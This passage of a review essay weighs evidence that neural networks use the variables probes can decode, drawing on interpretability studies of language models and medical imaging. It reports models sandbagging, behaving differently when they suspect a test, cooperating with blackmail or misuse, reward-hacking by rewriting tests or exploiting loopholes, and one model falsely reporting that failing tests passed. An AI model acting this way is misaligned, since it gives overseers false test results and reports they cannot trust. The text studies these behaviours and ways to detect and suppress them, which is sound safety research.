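Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5%, or about two percentage points, while a sentence telling the model that it was deployed recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when the model sandbags, it doesn't use the representation their probe found. This is plausible because the model had been told to do badly and may not have needed to work out whether it was being tested. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a model that decides to sandbag by itself.

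Steering with learned features recovered up to 25%, and features related to deception and testing were among the most effective. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. Random guessing on these four-option questions would give 25% accuracy, which counts as a 22% recovery. So an edit that just scrambled the model's answers would do as well as the emoticon feature and almost as well as the best one. These results don't show that the model's sandbagging depended on test awareness.

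### Harmful actions in developers' tests

The most worrying results concern Anthropic's Claude models. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, includes the experiment. Suppression made the model mention tests less often and sometimes misbehave more often. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a later review, reports that misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%.

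An increase from zero suggests that the normal test result was too favourable, but it can be attributed to test awareness only if unrelated vectors of the same strength leave the rate close to zero. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) repeated Anthropic's method on the open-weight model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. According to a second-hand summary by gentic.news, vectors unrelated to testing changed the blackmail rate about as much as the awareness vectors did. If that is right, the change in GLM-5's behaviour is not evidence that it acts on test awareness, and results from other models need the same check.

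Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports a similar experiment. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. This might mean that Opus 4.6 would cooperate with misuse more often in deployment than in tests. Anthropic also offers a less worrying explanation, that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also do this during real misuse attempts, and suppression would remove a safeguard that works in deployment too. The steering result fits both explanations. Comparing refusal rates for similar requests in tests and in real use would help to separate them.

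Test results can be less trustworthy when a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, even if nobody has shown that this awareness changes its behaviour. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, according to its system card, which Simon Willison quotes. The model's output in all three often mentioned that it might be in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

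Newer models also show signs of evaluation awareness. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that the model mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did, although one automated audit found the reverse. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5 has significant evaluation awareness, which it doesn't always verbalise. These observations show that the models recognise some tests, but not whether their behaviour depends on that recognition. Neither the steering results from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 nor the controlled experiments on much smaller open models can settle that question for later models.

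## Do agents trained against a grader act on what they encode about reward?

Language models trained with rewards can encode facts about the grader, such as which wrong answers its tests will accept. In several studies from 2026, researchers changed how often models cheated on coding tasks by editing directions in the models' activations. The best of these experiments show that models use the edited directions. It is harder to tell what the directions represent, because a model that is about to cheat is often also facing a hard task, failing at it, or about to submit its work.

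### Scoring well without doing the task

For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests. For other tasks, it may be a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers want programs that work and answers that help, so passing the tests and getting a high score from the second model are only reward correlates. Signs that a shortcut will pass the grader, such as a test that checks very little, can also be reward correlates.

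Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. In CoinRun, the coin was separated from the end of the level only after training, and the agent then lost reward. A model that hacks its reward still scores well, so we can't detect the hacking from the reward. A decorrelated test therefore needs a separate measure of the intended task, such as a fuller set of tests that the model can't tamper with.

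Information about reward in a model's activations is not in itself a bad sign. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a capable model may encode how likely its current attempt is to succeed. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts reward from a model's hidden states to make training more efficient. As with a value function, such a prediction needn't affect which action the model chooses.

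A probe can also seem to detect cheating when it only detects that a run is going badly. Suppose half of a model's runs go badly, and the model cheats in half of those and in none of the others. A probe that recognised only whether a run was going badly would have an AUROC of 0.83 for cheating across all runs, but only 0.5 among the runs that were going badly. Researchers therefore need to compare cheating runs with honest runs that are also going badly.

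### How one model learned what its tests accept

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, while it learned to hack its reward. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A complete set, which did not affect the reward, measured whether the programs worked. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. During training, the pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

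Beigi and colleagues use the name PRIME, from the initials of their title, for what they think the model learned. It has three components:

1. Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program solves the task.
2. Proxy recognition is predicting whether a limited set of tests would accept the program.
3. Exploit reasoning is identifying how a program could pass those tests without solving the task.

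At each stage of training, the researchers showed the model the same programs and asked it one question about each component. Two other language models scored its answers from 0 to 5. The researchers then built a direction for each component by subtracting the average activation just before answers that scored 0 or 1 from the average just before answers that scored 4 or 5. These directions predicted high scores on new examples with AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness self-assessment, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. On a type of loophole not used to build the directions, the AUROCs were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. With shuffled labels, they were near chance.

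These scores show that the activations predict how the model will answer questions about a finished program, but not that the model encodes the same things while writing its own. The questions also mention a limited evaluator, which the model might not otherwise have considered.

The components appeared in order, and all of them came before frequent hacking.

| | Step when it appeared in activations | Step when it appeared in answers |
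|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues define it as a hack rate of at least 25% in two evaluations in a row.

The PRIME score is the share of hacked programs for which the model's answers scored at least 4 on all three components. It predicted later hacking better than current behaviour alone did. Versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high PRIME score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%.

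This makes the score a promising early warning, but it doesn't show that PRIME causes hacking, since many abilities improve early in training. The score also explained 77% of the variation between versions in how often they gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, but Beigi and colleagues accept that this is only a correlation.

### What happened when researchers removed PRIME

Removing all three PRIME directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions, directions built from shuffled labels, or a direction for coding success lowered it less. On coding problems without the exploitable tests, removing the PRIME directions barely changed accuracy (0.61 to 0.59), but removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 0.44. The model probably uses the PRIME directions when it hacks, since a loss of programming ability doesn't fully explain the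 drop in hacking.

Beigi and colleagues nevertheless don't consider the ablation "a clean mitigation". It also led to fewer programs that passed the training tests and partly solved the task, and more that failed even the training tests. The directions may therefore carry whatever the model uses to pass its tests, honestly or not. The strength of the edit also matters. The researchers multiplied the subtracted part by a factor chosen on other tasks, and a factor above 1 would remove the information and also push the activations in the opposite direction.

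The study also shows that a model can retain information about the loopholes while rarely exploiting them. It copied the model at about step 180, when the model hacked 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards. With two of the three loopholes closed, 85% to 91% of hacks used the remaining one. With the reward based on the complete tests, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73.

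The original reward was restored after 80 steps of this training. Sustained hacking then returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear the first time. The knowledge measured by the PRIME score may have made this faster return possible, but the model may simply have kept its ability to write the hacks.

A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. Of the instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score (0.82) but the lowest hacking rate (48%). Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking.

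### Does a failing task push a model to cheat?

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, built a direction they call task badness without any examples of hacking. They had language models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, and subtracted the average activation for stories where the task went well from the average for stories where it went badly. When they told a model that its fix had failed the tests N times, the activations moved further along this direction as N rose to about 10. Changing how many seconds the tests had taken had no comparable effect.

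The main test used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests that can be passed only by cheating. In Qwen3.6-27B, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activation vector in the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test. In honest runs it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77. But 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which cheating runs cheated, so a high level alone did not mean the model would cheat.

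On one task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, the researchers subtracted several directions from the activation vector, each scaled to a quarter of that vector's length.

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

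The directions for difficulty and impossibility had only slightly more effect than nostalgia, so neither explains most of the result. The negative mood in the task-badness direction appears to matter more. The researchers split that direction into a part that 53 emotion directions could account for and a remainder. At the same strength, subtracting the emotional part lowered cheating to 33%, and subtracting the remainder lowered it to 70%.

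The edit worked by making the model more persistent. It still recognised that the tests were contradictory, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer. Runs that still ended in cheating did so at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without the edit. A limit on submissions ended the honest runs, so some might have turned into cheating if they had continued.

Doubling the strength ended cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. It still solved the ordinary version of the task in all 20 runs, so a normal test of skill did not detect the damage.

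Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also estimate that their main steering dose was about ten times the natural rise before a hack. Half that dose, still about five times the natural rise, lowered cheating only from 97% to 83%. The model's later layers clearly respond to task badness, but the natural rise may account for only a small part of its cheating.

The results also differed between models. In Gemma-4-31B, steering lowered cheating on an impossible task from 42% to 20%, while steering along a matched random direction had no significant effect. On a second benchmark, where the model could copy a competitor's work, steering had no significant effect. The researchers think the model may not have treated copying as cheating, because the instructions didn't clearly forbid it.

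In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so it marked failure rather than cheating. Subtracting the task-badness direction lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. But subtracting one of two random directions lowered it to 0.7%, apparently by making the model reason for longer and solve more problems honestly. The effect was therefore not specific to task badness under a rule set in advance.

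### Directions built from shortcuts and hacks

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a direction closer to hacking itself. They wrote pairs of sentences, with one sentence about gaming a measure and the other about pursuing its purpose. In one pair, the first speaker closes support tickets without fixing the problem because the metric counts closed tickets, and the second fixes the problem. Both sentences mention the metric, so the difference between them shouldn't just represent the presence of a grader.

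They then trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacking attempts from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions for verbosity, formality and code style. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

To suppress hacking, Wu and Tang removed the positive part of the activations along the shortcut direction while the models generated their attempts. With this edit, the hack rate was 72.3% in Phi-4-mini-instruct and 53.4% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% without it. This suggests that the direction contributes to hacking, but they don't report removing a random direction for comparison. They also made the edit during training, so the models may have learned different strategies.

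A penalty during training worked better. For each attempt, they calculated a shortcut score and standardised it within the group of attempts at the same problem, giving a value z. If z was above zero, they replaced the reward r with

r′ = r(1 − 2σ(z)).

This formula cancels or reverses the reward of every attempt with an above-average shortcut score, because σ(z) is at least 0.5 whenever z is above zero. Wu and Tang write that they read this score at the last token of the prompt, but all attempts at a problem share that prompt, so they would all get the same score and no penalty. Presumably they read the score from the attempts themselves.

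With this penalty, the models hacked 24.9% and 15.1% of the time. This shows that the score detects hacking well, but not that the direction causes it, because a penalty based on any accurate detector should have a similar effect. A penalty that used a separate language model to spot hacks, without using activations, also lowered the rates, to 31.6% and 23.6%.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, edited a finished model, Qwen3.5-27B. They built a direction by comparing sentences where the model planned a hack with sentences where it considered one and declined. Both came from runs on impossible tasks, so task difficulty can explain little of the difference.

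Their edit, called capping, changed the activations only when they went too far towards hacking. If p is the position of the activations along the direction v and τ is the limit, the edit is

h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)v.

With no limit, the model hacked in 27% of 60 runs on impossible tasks and solved 75% of the ordinary versions. With the three strictest limits, it hacked in 0% to 3% of runs on impossible tasks and solved 72% to 77% of the ordinary versions.

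However, Meek and colleagues found that the "decline" end of the direction also partly represents being about to finish and act, because the model usually declined a hack just before submitting its failing program. Steering away from hacking therefore also made the model readier to submit. Here the model may have hacked less partly because it stopped sooner, whereas the model in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment hacked less because it kept working.

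Steering towards the hacking end of the direction also made the model write more short stories in which the main character lied, so the direction may represent dishonesty more generally. The results include no random direction for comparison, which is a serious gap given how strongly a random direction affected GPT-OSS-20B.

### A feature that predicts hacking may not drive it

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, show how far a hacking score can diverge from actual hacking. They trained versions of a Qwen model on harmless examples, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the harmless version's activations from the hacking version's, and used its output as a hacking score while the models played a text-based household game. They had added actions to the game that raise the game score without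 completing the task, such as choosing an easy grader.

| Training examples | Average hacking score | Reported share of exploit actions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mixture with the fewest hacks | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Middle mixture | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mixture with the most hacks | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Hacking only | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The model with the highest hacking score rarely exploited the game, while the model with the second-highest score exploited it far more than any other. The score was bound to be high in the model trained only on hacks, because the classifier had learned to recognise that model. The score may therefore mainly reflect how a model was trained.

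The reported exploit rates appear to be twice the true rates. A rate of 45% in that model's 609 steps would mean 274 exploits, but the study reports only 184 across all five models. Halving every rate gives almost exactly that total and doesn't change how the models compare.

Across all five models, the score predicted whether the next action would be an exploit with an AUROC of 0.769. This figure pools the models, as the pneumonia networks' scores pooled two hospitals. If the halved rates are right, about 137 of the 184 exploits came from one model, and a score that only identified which actions came from that model would have an AUROC of 0.84. Testing the score within a single model is therefore better. In the model that exploited most, its AUROC was 0.834, but this was the best result from several settings and was based on only 39 exploits.

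*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that activations often revealed reward hacking while the visible text still looked harmless. This is evidence that the activations predict hacking, but it doesn't show that the models use the encoded information. Steering against a hacking direction reduced exploitation in only some of the mixed models, so Wilhelm and Kao treat it as evidence that the direction matters in selected cases.

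### Use, reliance and prediction

Most of these directions still have at least one plausible alternative meaning, which a further control could test.

| Direction | What else it may represent | Control that would help | Best supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Any attempt to satisfy the tests | Remove it from the copy trained on complete tests, which seldom hacks | Use |
| Task badness in Qwen | Low mood or giving up | Hold it at its level from early in the run, and allow more submissions | Use, at large doses |
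| Task badness in GPT-OSS | Failure | Test more random directions and compare runs of equal length | Prediction of failure |
| Shortcut | Code that rewrites tests | Compare failed and successful rewrites, and remove random directions | Prediction, with some evidence of use |
| Hack minus decline | Readiness to submit, or dishonesty | Steer with each part separately and with random directions | Probable use |
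| Wilhelm and Kao's hacking score | The kind of training a model had | Test it within one model at a time | Prediction |

The clearest evidence of reliance on a reward correlate is behavioural and comes from Wu and Tang's models. After training with tests it could rewrite, Phi-4-mini-instruct hacked 99.9% of the time when it had the chance. When it could no longer change the tests, it solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without access to the tests. This shows that the model had learned to depend on changing its tests, but not that the dependence works through the shortcut direction.

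None of the activation edits to a finished model meets the full definition of reliance, which requires that removing the direction restore at least part of the performance lost on the intended task, as setting floor colour to zero did for agent B in the corridor. Beigi and colleagues report more failures after removing PRIME. Meek and colleagues' edits led to more honest submissions, but no honest program can pass the tests on an impossible task. Repeating the PRIME ablation on solvable problems where the model normally hacks, and counting how many more programs pass the complete tests, would measure any restored performance directly.

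## How much evidence is needed before decodability counts as reliance?

A successful probe should make us only slightly more confident that a network uses a confound, because probes can decode many variables that networks ignore. Behavioural tests and controlled ablations are much stronger evidence. How much evidence someone needs also depends on what they plan to do about the confound. Measuring errors separately for each group of patients does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but removing information from a network can make its diagnoses worse, so it calls for stronger evidence.

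### The weight of a probe result

Suppose there are 1,000 trained networks, each with one suspected confound, and 20% of the networks use theirs. A probe decodes the confound in every network that uses it and in 90% of those that don't. These figures, like the error rates below, are invented for illustration.

The probe then succeeds on all 200 networks that use the confound and on 720 of the 800 that don't. Only 200 of the 920 successes come from networks that use it, so a success raises our estimate of the probability that a network uses the confound from 20% to 22%.

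The result depends mostly on the assumption that probes can decode 90% of unused confounds. If they could decode only 30%, a success would raise the estimate to 45%. For variables that are visible in the input, 90% is probably closer. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict deaths in intensive care from 34,386 patient records. They measured how well a probe could read various attributes from this network, and how well separate models could predict the same attributes from the records alone. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, depending on the type of separate model. So they could largely have predicted which probes would succeed without looking at the network. The link may be weaker for images, since the patient records contain many of these attributes directly.

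Dartmouth Health describes a study in which networks seemed to predict from knee X-rays whether people drink beer. The study shows how easily an irrelevant variable can become predictable, but it doesn't show what a network for diagnosing knee problems would encode, because the researchers trained these networks to predict beer drinking.

A perfect probe score may not even help locate the part of the network that matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, but editing the activations had its largest effect at layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, a probe worked well only in some layers, and editing a single direction had no effect.

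Some probes succeed without decoding the intended variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that responds to how common a word is. Good baselines catch many of these cases. A probe is less likely to beat them when the network doesn't use the variable, so beating them is stronger evidence that it does.

### What two further tests add

Suppose a counterfactual test, such as repainting the floor, is positive for 90% of networks that use the confound and 5% of those that don't. For a controlled ablation, suppose the rates are 80% and 10%.

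| Evidence | Networks that use the confound | Networks that don't | Share that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Probe succeeds | 200 | 720 | 22% |
| Counterfactual test is also positive | 180 | 36 | 83% |
| Ablation is also positive | 144 | 3.6 | 98% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the last two tests. Without the probe, the final figure would be 97.3% instead of 97.6%. The starting estimate matters more than the probe, since the same three results would give 89% if only 5% of the networks used the confound.

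The calculation assumes that the tests err independently, so that an ablation still has only a 10% chance of a false positive when the counterfactual test has already given one. But the errors may be correlated. Suppose blue paint makes the goal harder to see. Repainting the floor then changes the actions of an agent that ignores colour. If the experimenter builds the ablation direction from the same pairs of images, that direction partly represents how visible the goal is, so removing it changes the actions too.

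If every false positive in the counterfactual test came from a flaw like this, all 36 of those networks would also pass the ablation test. Of the 180 networks that passed both tests, 144 would then use the confound, or 80%. That is slightly lower than before the ablation, because some networks that use the confound fail the ablation test while none of the false positives do. If the shared flaw caused half of the 36 false positives, the figure would be 88%. A second test is therefore most useful when it uses different data and a different way of isolating the variable.

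The 98% is also an estimate of use, not reliance. If half of the confounds that networks use reduce performance when the correlation breaks, the estimate for reliance is 49%. Only a test where the correlation no longer holds can raise that estimate much further.

### Four possible outcomes

The behavioural test and the ablation can give conflicting results. The table uses the same illustrative rates and applies to cases where a probe has already decoded the variable. "Behaviour" means the agent's actions or the network's diagnosis.

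| Changing the variable in the input | Ablating the probe's direction | Chance that the network uses the variable | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | 98% | The network uses the variable through this direction, or both tests share a flaw | Break the correlation and measure performance |
| Behaviour changes | No change | 53% | The network uses another copy of the variable, or the input change altered something relevant | Train new probes after the edit, and copy in whole layers from the run with the changed input |
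| No change | Behaviour changes | 19% | The ablation removed task information or opened a dormant pathway, or a redundant cue hid the effect of changing the input | Change all the suspected cues together, and make random edits of the same size |
| No change | No change | Less than 1% | The network ignores the variable in these situations, or both tests were too weak | Run both tests on a variable the network must use, and search for rarer situations |

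The percentages in the middle two rows are the least reliable because they depend heavily on why the tests fail. For example, if a network is known to store several copies of a variable, a negative ablation result is weak evidence, and the second row should stay close to 83%. The interpretation of the third row depends on how many situations the experimenter tried. If changing every suspected cue has no effect in any of them, the ablation result is probably an artefact.

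### When the probe fails

In the calculation above, we assumed that probes always decode a confound that the network uses, so a failed probe would prove that the network doesn't use it. Real probes sometimes miss such confounds. If they miss 5%, the probe fails on 10 networks that use the confound and 80 that don't, so a failure lowers the probability that a network uses the confound from 20% to 11%.

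A failed probe supports a stronger conclusion when the network's output is a weighted sum of the features being probed. For example, an X-ray network's disease score is one of the weighted sums that a linear probe on its last layer of features could have learned. If even the best weighted sum can't distinguish two hospitals, the disease score can't either, so the network doesn't give one hospital's patients generally higher scores. The network could still be using the hospital's identity if the effect of recognising it cancels another difference between the patients.

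A probe for a variable may also fail when the network already has the information it will later use to calculate that variable. In the counting networks in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probes for the count did badly in the early layers. But when the researchers copied the activations of an extra object into those layers, the predicted count rose from one to two. Each square of the image was either black or empty, so a probe for whether a square was filled would presumably have worked. The network needed that information to compute the count in later layers.

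The probe may also have had too few examples. The counting study used 750 of its 1,000 images for training, and each activation had 768 numbers. That was enough for over 90% accuracy in the final layers, but a weaker signal might need more data. Experimenters can check this by training the probe on more and more examples and seeing whether its score is still rising.

### Which variables to test first

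So many variables are decodable that researchers need a way to choose which ones to test. Drenkow and colleagues propose G-AUDIT, a method that ranks attributes by two measures. Their paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

Utility is how much an attribute A reveals about the correct label Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute. The method also adjusts this value for chance and for the number of categories. Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute from the data. It is the mutual information between A and the model's prediction of A, on cases that the model has not seen in training.

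A model might detect the attribute only by recognising the disease. For example, if one hospital has many more ill patients, signs of illness help to identify it. So when the disease affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues train separate models on ill and healthy patients. They don't do this when the label is a consequence of the data, because comparing only cases with the same outcome can create false correlations. Among patients who died, for instance, those without an injury are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the population.

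The task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in a set of 25,331 images. The method's results on these images show why detectability alone is a poor guide to reliance.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | Score of a probe on the trained network (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.583 |
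| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

F1 combines how many cases of a category the probe finds with how often it is right when it predicts that category. A ranking by F1 would put sex and skin colour, which reveal almost nothing about malignancy in this dataset, above image width. But the F1 scores aren't fully comparable, because the study divided age into 18 categories and sex has only two.

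Year, height and width probably indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. The models could still detect the original height and width after the researchers resized every image to the same square, so other features of the image must carry information about them.

A utility of 0.05 means that an attribute and a label match in about 63% of cases, if each has two equally common values. To see how much harm such a correlation could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, perfectly detectable mark to the images and varied its utility, then tested the trained networks on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, AUROC fell by up to about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and a correlation rarely reverses completely.

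*Data AUDIT* (2023) reports that an earlier version of the method, when compared with hundreds of trained networks, also reliably identified nearly invisible artefacts that biased them. Utility and detectability are therefore a reasonable basis for an initial estimate of how likely a network is to use a confound.

But these measures describe the data, not a particular network. In the corridor, floor colour is perfectly detectable and matches the goal side in 90% of training cases, which gives it a utility of 0.53. G-AUDIT would rate it as a high risk for both agents, although agent A ignores it. Mathias Unberath, the project's senior researcher, similarly says in ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* that developers have little control over which features a model ends up using.

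The method also can't flag an attribute that nobody recorded, such as the inverted colours that Zech and colleagues found only by looking at the images. It can miss attributes that matter only in combination. If a lesion's malignancy depended on which camera took its picture in which year, neither camera nor year might have any utility alone. A high score also doesn't make an attribute a confound. In the intensive care records, the use of a ventilator was highly detectable, but it is also a real sign of severe illness. Drenkow and colleagues accept that medical expertise is needed to tell such signs from confounds.

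For an agent, utility should measure how much the variable reveals about which action earns reward, not about how much reward to expect. Experimenters should also repeat the measurement during training, since an agent's own behavior can create new correlations.

### The audit

*Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes an earlier audit for programs that predict which proteins interact. Its researchers first benchmark a program and then test it on independent data. If it does much worse there, they change the data or the model to find out why, and only then try to remove the bias. That order suits an audit with no particular suspect. When researchers already suspect a variable, they can test it more directly:

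1. **Name the confound.** State which feature the network is supposed to use instead, and measure how closely the two were correlated in training. Decide in advance how large an effect would matter.
2. **Probe for it.** Compare the score with those from an untrained network and from the raw input, and use a simple probe. If the probe fails, continue with the behavioural test anyway when the confound had high utility.
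3. **Test behaviour.** Change only the confound and measure the change in the network's output, in common situations and in rare ones.
4. **Ablate it with controls.** Remove the probe's direction, check that the variable is gone, and compare the effect with that of random edits.
5. **Break the correlation.** Measure how much performance falls compared with a reference network, and whether neutralising the confound closes the gap.

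Steps 3 and 5 need enough cases. If a network detects disease in 36 of 40 ill women, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 96%. A comparison with men could easily miss a ten-point difference. With 360 of 400, the interval narrows to 87% to 93%.

In step 4, the experimenter should choose the direction on one set of cases and measure its effect on another. Tiwari and colleagues did this to check their study of a truthfulness probe. On new statements, removing the features that both the probe and the model appeared to use flipped 12.2% of answers. Removing features that only the probe used flipped 8.5%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. The order was the same in the main result, but the first two figures were much further apart, at 27% and 6%. The difference is partly due to set size, since the 27% came from removing 54 features and the 12.2% from removing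 28.

The audit can end at step 3 if changing the confound has no effect and the same test does detect a variable that the network must use. The auditor can then report that the network encodes the confound and that no use was found in the situations tested. If performance does not drop in step 5, the network uses the confound but does not rely on it in those situations. A purely behavioural audit would leave out steps 2 and 4, which need access to the activations. It could still show that the network relies on the confound, but not which part of the activations is responsible.

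### Acting before there is proof

Some people argue that developers should act on decodability alone when a mistake could cause grave harm and testing is weak. Both conditions often hold in radiology. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* notes that chest X-ray networks have underdiagnosed women, Black patients and people with poor access to care, and that the effect was largest for patients in more than one group. Doctors also can't easily catch a network misusing race, since they can't see race in the images.

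Published tests rarely settle whether a model relies on a variable that can be decoded from it. ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* reports on an Osaka Metropolitan University review of 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients in each demographic group and the product's performance in those groups. More than half of the products had just one validation study. For tuberculosis detectors, 67% of the datasets were at risk of having too few patients to compare men and women reliably. For many products, then, there is no evidence that they use race or sex mainly because they haven't been tested enough.

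*Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* lists, among other remedies, a training penalty that discourages a network from depending too much on protected attributes. Someone who takes the precautionary view might apply this penalty to every attribute that a probe can decode.

The opposing view is that developers should show that the network uses the variable before removing it, because removal can do harm and may not help. In the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, removing race left the racial gap in performance almost unchanged. Brown and colleagues found that weakening the encoding of age didn't reliably make acne diagnoses fairer. Removal can even harm a network that ignores the variable, as residualisation did to agent A.

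Removing one attribute may also leave another that has the same effect. Drenkow and colleagues examined the task of finding stigmatising language in medical notes. For two of the three kinds of language, the clinical department was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of paediatrics patients were Black, and all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female. A model that relied on the department could therefore perform differently by race and sex even if it encoded neither.

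A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let p be the probability that the network relies on the variable, H the harm this would cause, r the share of that harm that removal would prevent, and C the cost of removal, including lost accuracy. Removal is worthwhile if

p · r · H > C.

Suppose H is 100 and C is 5. If removal would prevent half of the harm, it is worthwhile when p is above 10%. A successful probe alone might then be enough, since a 22% chance of use and a 50% chance that use becomes reliance give p = 11%. If removal would prevent only a tenth of the harm, p has to exceed 50%, and even the probe, the counterfactual test and the ablation together would fall just short.

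Greater harm strengthens the case for acting early, but only if the action works. Even proof that a network uses a variable doesn't show that removing it will help, because the network may use it to correct for a poor scanner, in which case removal would make errors more unequal. Developers can measure the effect of removal without first proving use, by comparing the original and edited networks on data where the correlation no longer holds. Yang and colleagues found that networks with weaker encoding had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, which is a reason to try removal even when the evidence of use is incomplete.

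There are also precautions other than removing the information. A hospital that learns that a network encodes race can measure the network's errors by group, or have a radiologist check every image until enough results are available. A developer who finds that an agent encodes whether it is being tested can trust its test results less. A successful probe can justify these steps because their C is low. Permanently removing the information needs better evidence, preferably from a trial of the edited network on the patients or situations it will be used for.
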